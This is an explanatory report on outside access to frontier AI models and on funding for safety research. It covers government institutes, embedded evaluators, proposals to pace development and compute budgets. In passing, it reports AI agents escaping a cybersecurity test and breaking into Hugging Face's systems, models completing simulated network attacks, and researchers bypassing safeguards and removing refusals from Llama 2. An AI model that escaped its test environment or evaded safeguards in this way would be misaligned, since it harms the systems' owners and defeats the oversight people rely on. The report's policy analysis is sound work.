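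Company research also has more influence on the field than its share of papers would indicate. The universities produced about two thirds of the safety papers, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities. Companies with privileged access can thus also steer outside researchers towards the questions that the companies find useful and have published methods for.

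### State institutes that test unreleased models

A government institute can get access to unreleased models without having to sell them. UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to a column in Mint, which calls it the best-funded agency of its kind. The column puts the annual budget of CAISI, its American counterpart within the standards agency NIST, at $10 million. UK AISI also funds research elsewhere through its Alignment Project grants.

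Neither institute can require a company to provide a model for testing. No British law gives UK AISI that power, and the American institute began in 2024 with voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies still have reason to cooperate, because government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and a good result from them is more credible than a company's own assurance. OpenAI states in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that the outside assessors of its o3 model worked with early versions as well as the final release candidates.

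The two institutes ran their first joint test on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 90% of the hacking tasks meant for non-experts but only 36% of the apprentice-level ones. The testers also got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked.

In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations, had carried out a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. No model had managed this in the institute's earlier tests. In May the institute reported that a newer version succeeded more often. A university could not have obtained either result, because it had neither the model nor the institute's simulated network. The network had no active defenders, so the tests don't show how the model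 would do against a well-protected company. But the government learned from them about a dangerous ability while most of the public had no access to a model that had it.

The public sees only some of the institutes' findings. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it includes outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI decides which to include. CAISI has published few details of its evaluations. If an institute published something a company wanted to keep private, the company might give it less time with the next model.

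Governments also decide what their institutes study. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The companies in Strauss and colleagues' sample had also stopped publishing on bias, so the subject was left almost entirely to researchers without privileged access.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power under the EU's AI Act to evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can use this power when a company's documents are not enough to show that it is obeying the law, or to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole. It can require access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover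 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This removes the company's veto over testing, but the Act applies to models on the EU market, so a model that a company uses only internally may fall outside it. The Commission must protect trade secrets, and an evaluation need not end in a public report. The Commission will also need experts who can use the access. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the EU's AI Office invited specialists to a workshop on evaluating the most powerful models from inside the companies, an arrangement that Anthropic and OpenAI were by then introducing voluntarily.

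### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In the summer of 2026, during a cybersecurity test, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. That September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". Both companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that includes independent evaluation but sets no rules for it.

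GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains what evaluators working inside a company could add. Much of the risk depends on how a developer uses and supervises its models internally, and a tester who has only the model cannot see that. For example, a company may have software that raises an alarm when an agent tries to leave its test environment. An evaluator inside the company can find out whether anyone reads the alarms. GovAI recommended continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

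Within days of Amodei's promise, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a list which calls for evaluators to control what they write, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and have no other significant business with the company. Anthropic's first choice of evaluator does not meet the last condition. On the day the list appeared, the company announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would evaluate its models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two firms have run a joint business group since December 2025.

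Accenture and Anthropic each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, or at least $200 million a year on average, which is more than twice UK AISI's annual budget. Evaluators funded this heavily by a company may well be competent, but they have a lot to lose by displeasing it. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and it was discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own money.

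The promised editorial freedom turned out to be negotiable. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek approval over whole reports. To judge a model's risks, evaluators need some of the information that companies regard as trade secrets, such as how the model was trained.

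On 15 October Anthropic announced better terms for METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, with Apollo's at OpenAI. Apollo's terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

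| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| What they can examine | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can | Selected models, some of them unreleased, with training data and records of flagged behaviour |
| Restrictions | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No access to the internal messaging system; OpenAI must know before any substantive talk with an employee it has not approved |
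| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public | Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work |

METR's terms improve on its earlier practice. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies shared their most capable internal models and then approved which non-public information could appear. By mid-October, only METR had full employee-like access at Anthropic. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical risks, still needed approval to publish.

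OpenAI's arrangement is more restricted. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She considers these conversations important because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme did not fulfil Altman's promise.

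There is also a gap in what the four are to study. ITPro's account of their tasks covers alignment, training runs, monitoring and the quality of OpenAI's own tests. GovAI had also recommended a review of the security controls and permissions that limit a company's agents. ITPro's account does not mention one, even though agents that had escaped from a test carried out the break-in at Hugging Face.

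Employees may be reluctant to talk even where the rules allow it. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

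Evaluators also have their own reasons to be cautious about what they publish. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated the attack on Hugging Face at OpenAI's invitation. They had planned to spend two days at the company but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting evaluators after an incident had affected what they wrote and redacted. A rule against company vetoes would not prevent this kind of self-restraint.

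METR's investigation at Anthropic, which was separate from the new programme, gives some idea of what inside access can produce. METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research. An outsider could not have made the estimate, because the evidence included test scores for models that nobody outside the company had seen.

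An outsider cannot fully check it either. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. He said Anthropic withheld what drives the acceleration because the information is commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, which would increase the danger. Both reasons may be valid, but a reader cannot tell which one led Anthropic to remove a given passage.

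Better access also does not improve the methods themselves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that researchers can learn much from a test about a model's behaviour in other settings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #197* that by early December Amodei had published a second essay, this one on what AI legislation should include. Until the United States has such a law, a company there can still decline to invite evaluators back if it dislikes their findings.

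## The case for slowing development so that safety research can catch up

Public laboratories and evaluators inside companies would add to safety research, but the companies could keep developing models as fast as before. Supporters of a slowdown also want companies to develop models more slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that a company finishes a new leading model every four months and that ten researchers need eight months to study one thoroughly. When they finish, the company is two models ahead. Twenty researchers might need only five months, but eighty probably couldn't finish in one, because some steps can't start until others have ended. If the company spent eight months on each model, the original ten researchers could keep up.

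### From a pause to a slower pace

LAION wrote its petition in reply to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. In March 2023 the institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the time to agree on safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop voluntarily. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. No leading company announced a pause, and that July Musk launched his own AI company, xAI. In October 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost all mental work. That letter drew over 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for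 AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

In 2026 similar demands came from inside the companies. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported on "Pacing the Frontier", a statement the workers published on 28 July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research. They wanted these tools available in case they became necessary, but did not yet ask for a slowdown. Company leaders also supported the statement. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* recorded that Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's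 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

That September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that more capable agents that behaved as badly as those that broke into Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He wanted companies to let in embedded evaluators, and companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

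Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time had little ability to deceive anyone or act on their own. In his view, studying them to prevent the dangers of later models was like studying human psychology in bacteria. He believed that researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

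This somewhat understates the value of the earlier proposal. Amodei also values a slowdown because it gives society time to deliberate, and a slowdown in 2023 would have done that too. If extra time is valuable because researchers can use it to study the newest models, most of the benefit goes to people with access to those models, and academics without access can do little with the time.

### Who agreed, who refused and what changed

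Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, supported Amodei's essay. US President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

Supporters did not all mean the same thing by a slowdown. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This would be worse for outside researchers than no slowdown, because they would wait longer to see the models while the companies kept learning as fast as before.

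On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and now waited 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* adds that the company had moved some staff to safety and security and planned to move another 100. Amodei had hoped for one or two years, but he considered six weeks a substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay.

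Amodei wanted Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days on all frontier companies. Representative Greg Casar thought this far too little. He and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban superintelligence, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam instead objected that such rules would let the largest companies shut out competitors, and that Amodei had said nothing about how to control the officials who enforced them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wanted him to say whether he would favour a pause that included every relevant country, since the answer would show whether he objects to any pause or only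 to a unilateral one.

A law seemed possible but not imminent. The Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate that November, according to podcast host Rob Wiblin. He thought an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but overriding Trump's veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House.

### Would a slowdown bind the wrong people?

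LAION feared that a slowdown would restrict open researchers but not secret ones. The actual proposals would restrict open researchers less than it feared. The Future of Life Institute set its limit above GPT-4, so LAION's facility could have trained the GPT-4-class models it wanted during the pause, though nothing stronger. Amodei's rules are for frontier companies, and Anthropic exempts safety work from its waiting period.

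The strictest detailed plan is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that chip factories, chip buyers and data centres would have to register with the government and accept inspections. A public supercomputer of the size LAION had in mind would presumably come under the same rules as Google's, which would make it more burdensome to run but would not prohibit it.

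The danger to open research is less direct. Rules about large computing centres would stop working if someone published a way to train dangerous models on modest hardware, so one commenter on Plan A wanted to let only cleared researchers see such work. The AI Futures Project itself would make companies disclose their research ideas to the public. LAION would have good reason to welcome the project's version of a slowdown but fear the commenter's.

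Whether secret developers could evade a slowdown depends on what inspectors can see. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments could use computing power to monitor AI developers and enforce limits, although some methods still needed basic research. Advanced chips are convenient to control because only a few companies design them and only a few factories can make them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would, under the plan, send all these chips to data centres that both sides audit.

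It is harder to establish what the chips are being used for. Cloud providers can tell training from everyday use, but distinguishing safety research from capabilities work is much harder, as the economist Li Gan points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its research compute relies on rough labels from a single week. A 14-day wait is even harder to check from outside, because the chips keep running and only the purpose of the work changes. Checking it requires someone on site, which is why Amodei treats embedded evaluators as the basis for the rest of his plan.

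A state that wanted to cheat would not admit evaluators, and a slowdown might raise the reward for cheating. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that if the agreement collapses, or one side breaks it in secret, the race that follows could be much faster than if nobody had slowed down. A secret project might reach superintelligence within a week, and fear of this would tempt others to move first. If the chance of extinction without a deal is 99%, a faster race adds little risk, but if it is 10% and progress would otherwise be slow, a failed deal could make matters much worse. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a defence of the plan, concedes that collapse and secret cheating are both dangers, and considers collapse more likely to be the serious one.

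LAION's prediction that rivals would continue development has held up best. The workers who signed "Pacing the Frontier" accepted that no company could slow down alone without losing ground to its rivals. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company may prefer that all slow down rather than all race, yet each does better by racing, whatever the others choose. Government rules could solve the problem among American companies, but they would not bind China. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are in most cases no more than 6 to 12 months behind, so the United States could slow down alone for about that long before losing its lead.

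The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would protect the lead over China by restricting its access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. These restrictions make a unilateral slowdown easier but probably make a joint one harder, because the Global Times objected to such barriers. The two governments have at least agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, though that is a much smaller step than inspecting each other's data centres.

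### Gan's model of who should pay for safety research

A company can give safety research more computing power without slowing anything down, if it takes the power from customers. Gan, who teaches at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model to compare this with taking it from capability research, the work that makes models stronger. It works as follows:

1. A company divides its compute into shares for capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i), so that x + s + i = 1. At what Gan calls full speed, the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. Total compute doubles every six months.
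2. Capability research takes AI from automating programming to outperforming the top human experts, in 18 months at full speed. Its pace rises with the square root of its compute. Halving its share cuts the pace to 71% and delays the end by 4.1 months. The delay is that short because the company's total compute keeps growing.
3. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. Half of the learning at full speed needs no compute of its own, and the other half rises with the square root of the safety share. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.
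4. The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. It builds up with each month spent at a given level of capability and with each gain in capability. Knowledge multiplies it by e^(−S), so each addition of 0.69 to S halves all later danger.
5. Adding up the danger over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is P = 1 − e^(−H).
6. A regulator chooses the shares that make P as small as possible. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period, and no capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

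| Rule | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers pay, fixed shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| Customers pay, most of it early | 50% | Over a third at first, 5% from the halfway point in capability | The rest | 51% |

Early safety research is worth more because the knowledge protects against everything that comes later. It also takes less away from customers, since the company has less compute and weaker models to offer them at that stage. If the probability at full speed is 25%, the early rule reduces it to 14%. Although the percentages differ, the cumulative hazard falls by about half in both cases.

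These percentages follow from Gan's assumptions, which nobody has measured. He took the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, and used a judgement from the same example to set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the 75% to 40%. The model therefore assumes that safety research works and can't be evidence that it does. Gan also assumed that safety knowledge keeps its value as models get stronger, that safety research doesn't speed up capabilities, and that the danger ends when AI surpasses the experts. In a variant where the danger continues, a fixed rule with the same limit on lost services leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%. The model includes only one company, which obeys the regulator, and represents its rivals only through the 12-month deadline.

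The headline result also does not support slowing down, because capability research keeps its 50% throughout and every capability arrives on schedule. Under this limit on lost services, letting the regulator also slow capability research lowers the probability by less than one percentage point.

The case for slowing capability research is stronger when the regulator may ask more of customers, or when capability research starts with a larger share of compute, because each percentage point taken from it then causes less delay. Above a research share of 64%, Gan finds it better to take the extra compute from capability research, even if customers could use everything it would free up at the end. Anthropic's registration statement for its stock market listing implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. If all of that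 were research, Gan's result would favor slowing capability research, but the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the true research share may be below 64%.

### A minimum share for transparent safety research

Gan's equations give the same result whether a company publishes its safety research or keeps it secret. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a way to slow development that would ideally also make safety research transparent. The government could require companies to use at least a certain percentage of their compute for outside customers and another percentage for safety research, leaving the rest for capability research. It could then adjust the speed by changing the percentages. Setting the minimum for customers at 100% would stop the companies' capability research altogether.

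Even a small percentage of a company's spending on computing would pay for a lot of research. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to the figures Gan cites. Five per cent of that is $278 million in three months, roughly three times what UK AISI spends in a year. If the company had to publish the results of that research, outsiders would learn about current models without having to match its spending.

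They would still depend on the company to choose the questions and provide access to its models. A government could deal with this by reserving part of the safety share for outside researchers and giving them access to the company's current models. That would give LAION's researchers much of what they wanted from a public supercomputer, though the machines would belong to the company they were examining.

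Companies would also be tempted to label capability research as safety research, and some work, such as training models to follow instructions, is both. In Gan's tests, not knowing whether safety research also advanced capabilities worsened the regulator's results far more than not knowing how productive it was. Transparency helps because outside researchers who can read the work can dispute the label.

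The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, proposes specifying which kinds of automated AI research would be too dangerous and setting thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move resources to safety research or to new uses of existing models. Waiting for a threshold to be crossed would divert fewer resources if the danger never came, but safety researchers would get the extra resources only after the danger had arrived, and early spending does better in Gan's model.

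No American agency appears to have the power to impose compute shares. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that no statute mentions the allocation of compute, so Congress would probably have to pass a new one. The reader doubted that it could do so in time.

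## Money and computing power available outside the companies

Unless governments make companies reserve computing power for outside safety researchers, those researchers depend on public programmes, charities and whatever the companies choose to give. These sources provide enough for most kinds of safety research, but not for experiments that involve training a model as large as the companies' own.

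### What governments, charities and companies provide

In the United States, NSF leads the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing time, data and models from federal agencies and companies. The pilot began in January 2024 and reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years (Bruch, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, 2026). One of NAIRR's four goals is to make AI more interpretable, secure and trustworthy, but neither Bruch nor NSF mentions a share reserved for safety research.

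In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, for a NAIRR operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The award pays for coordination, a web portal and user support, so agencies and companies still have to supply the chips. A year earlier, Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* had put the planned spending at $35 million a year, so either NSF cut the plan or Tech Brew misread it.

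Britain has a programme that funds only safety research. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The average was about £450,000. The UK government announced the grants in February 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and said a second round would open that summer. The institute later wrote that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A university group that had counted on a second round would have had trouble keeping its staff.

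On 14 October 2026 Nvidia pledged computing time worth $250 million to British researchers over five years, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. That averages $50 million a year, more than the Alignment Project's whole first round, but a university can't pay salaries with computing time. Nvidia limits the donation to research on the safety and security of agents, and had not yet settled the cloud providers and commercial terms when it announced the pledge.

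Most of Nvidia's donation is for the wider British research community. Some will go to Imperial College London and to two new public laboratories, BOLD at Oxford and SOFAIR at University College London. The laboratories had received £60 million in British funding in June, as Saran reported in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (2026). BOLD's aim is similar to LAION's. Its researchers want universities and individuals to be able to help shape AI systems rather than rely only on models trained in secret, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI research lab* (2026). BOLD planned to start with 12 fellows and 18 doctoral students.

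The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, lends computing power for free. In September 2025 its cluster had 256 A100 GPUs, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020, according to the center's *Compute Cluster*. By then it accepted new outside users only if they already had a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy.

Some of the larger public machines, including the EU's AI gigafactories, are still only planned. California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, provided for a consortium to design a public cluster called CalCompute, with a report to the legislature due by 1 January 2027. Building the cluster would require a separate decision and separate funding.

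| Resource | Amount | Period | Funder | Share reserved for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | Computing time, data and models for about 900 teams and educators | First two and a half years, from January 2024 | NSF, with federal and private partners | None stated |
| NAIRR operations centre | $35 million | Five years from 2026 | NSF | None stated |
| UK Alignment Project | Over £27 million for over 60 projects | First round, 2025–26 | Governments, companies and charities | All |
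| Nvidia's pledge | Computing time worth $250 million | Five years | Nvidia | All, for work on agents |
| BOLD and SOFAIR | £60 million | Announced June 2026 | UK government | None stated |
| Center for AI Safety's cluster | 256 A100 GPUs | As of September 2025 | A non-profit | All |
| EU AI gigafactories | Up to seven centres | Construction expected from 2027 | EU, member countries and companies | None stated |
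| CalCompute | A plan for a public cluster | Report due by January 2027 | California | None stated |

### How large the gap is

DIGIT, a technology news site, called the Alignment Project's £27 million a rounding error beside the sums going into AI development. The four largest investors, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution to the project, £27 million is about $36 million. The ratio is therefore

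$725 billion / $36 million ≈ 20,000.

This ratio overstates the gap in safety research. Most of the $725 billion pays for data centres that serve customers, and the buildings will last for many years. Some of it has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses. The ratio also includes only one of several grant programmes.

Other comparisons give very different results. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) compares the $340 billion that the AI industry invested worldwide in 2021 with the $1.5 billion that US government agencies gave to academic AI research. The ratio is more than 225 to 1, though it compares companies worldwide with one country's government.

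A fairer comparison would count only spending on safety research, which can be roughly estimated for Anthropic. The company spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. Assuming that half of this went to research and 6% of that half went to safety, safety research used about $167 million of computing power in three months. At that rate, a year's spending would be about 18 times the Alignment Project's first round. The 6% is a rough estimate, and the project's money also has to pay salaries. Still, 18 to 1 for one company is probably a better guide to what outside researchers lack than 20,000 to 1.

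The gap in computing power has widened since LAION asked for 100,000 accelerators in March 2023. By the end of 2024, Elon Musk's xAI was training models on 100,000 H100 GPUs, then the best that Nvidia sold, as Klyman and colleagues noted. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. If each chip takes 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is enough for about 470,000 chips. The facility LAION proposed would have been among the largest in the world in 2023, but would now have about a fifth as many chips as Colossus 2.

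Public machines have not reached even LAION's figure. Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful computer, has 5,400 Nvidia chips that each combine a processor and a GPU, according to Nvidia's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*. Klyman and colleagues wrote that Switzerland's national centre had more than 10,000 H100s for academics. Swiss safety researchers have to share them with physicists and climate scientists.

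### How much computing power each kind of research needs

How much access to computing power matters depends on the research. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that in a 2024 survey, a typical academic working on AI could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Newer figures are hard to compare with these. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) gives an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users for 2024, or about one for every three people, but those users come from many sciences, and some may never need a GPU.

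Four GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 320 in total, are enough for a good deal of interpretability research. A model's weights usually take two bytes each, so a model with 70 billion parameters fills 140 gigabytes and leaves room to record its internal activity. Llama-3.1-405B fills 810 gigabytes, which requires at least eleven such GPUs and in practice two machines with eight each. An academic with four GPUs could study the smaller model on her own equipment but would need a shared service, such as the National Deep Inference Fabric, for the larger one.

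Now suppose she wins a £1 million grant, the most the Alignment Project normally gives. What she can do with it depends on the price of renting a GPU, assumed here to be $2.50 an hour:

1. The grant is worth about $1.34 million. She spends half on staff. By the salaries that Klyman and colleagues gave in 2024, $670,000 would pay six average American computer science professors for a year, or two research scientists at Meta.
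2. The other $670,000 buys 268,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of about 31 GPUs running day and night for a year.
3. Keeping Llama-3.1-405B on 16 GPUs for the whole year takes 140,000 of those hours and leaves 128,000.
4. With the rest she can train small models to find out where a fault comes from. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. For a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, that is 6 × 10²⁰.
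5. Meta reported that training Llama-3.1-405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and 30.8 million GPU-hours, or 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per GPU-hour. At that rate each small model takes about 500 GPU-hours, so she can train some 250 of them, leaving out different documents each time.

A higher price would mean fewer small models, but the grant would still cover both kinds of work. It would not cover building a large model. Repeating Meta's training run would cost $77 million at the same price, more than twice the whole first round of the Alignment Project. A company that trained a frontier model on 100,000 GPUs for two months would use 144 million GPU-hours. The academic's 268,000 GPU-hours would run that cluster for less than three hours.

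| Kind of research | What it needs | Affordable with a £1 million grant? |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, such as game theory or cryptography | An ordinary computer | Yes |
| Evaluation through a company's interface | Usage fees, for example $32,000 for a thousand eight-hour tasks at $4 an hour | Yes |
| Interpretability of models with 70 to 400 billion parameters | 4 to 16 GPUs | Yes |
| Training small models to trace a fault | About 500 GPU-hours for a billion parameters | Yes, hundreds of times |
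| Training experiments at frontier scale | Up to 100,000 GPUs or more for weeks or months | No |

Some well-known safety research cost far less than £1 million. Researchers using the Center for AI Safety's computing cluster found an automatic way to bypass the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models. Another team used the cluster to train Meta's Llama 2 to refuse fewer than 1% of harmful requests, on a budget of a few hundred dollars. For both projects, a clever method and a model to experiment on mattered much more than a supercomputer.

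The lack of computing power mainly rules out research on how frontier models acquire their faults. An academic might suspect that a certain kind of training text teaches models to deceive. She can test this on small models of increasing size and see whether the effect grows. But if deception appears only in models larger than she can afford to train, she would find no effect, just as she would if the text were harmless. To distinguish these cases, she would have to train two very large models, one with the text and one without.

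Even the new public and donated resources would hardly be enough. A year of Nvidia's donation buys 20 million GPU-hours at the assumed price, about two thirds of what Meta used to train Llama-3.1-405B, and many teams will have to share it. The 100 million GPU-hours a year that seven European countries were considering for their joint laboratory would cover three such training runs, enough for a serious experiment if the laboratory took up safety research.

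Researchers disagree about whether more computing power leads to better AI research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that papers whose authors had more computing power were also cited more. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion from papers at leading conferences on language processing. Citations are a poor measure of whether research makes AI safer, and counts of published papers omit the experiments that researchers never began for lack of computing power.

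### Dependence on AI companies

Some of the money and computing power in these outside programmes comes from the companies whose models researchers are supposed to examine. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic was among the first backers, and Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits when the project began in July 2025, according to the UK government's announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. In the United States, NSF counts more than 25 private partners in NAIRR.

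In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI stated that its grant did not influence how the Alignment Project chose its research. This is plausible for the first round, because experts had already reviewed a large pool of proposals when OpenAI joined. But the project's rules leave room for influence. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", and funders other than the British government may attach their own conditions to a grant. A company that joined early could use these rules to favour research it liked without vetoing any findings.

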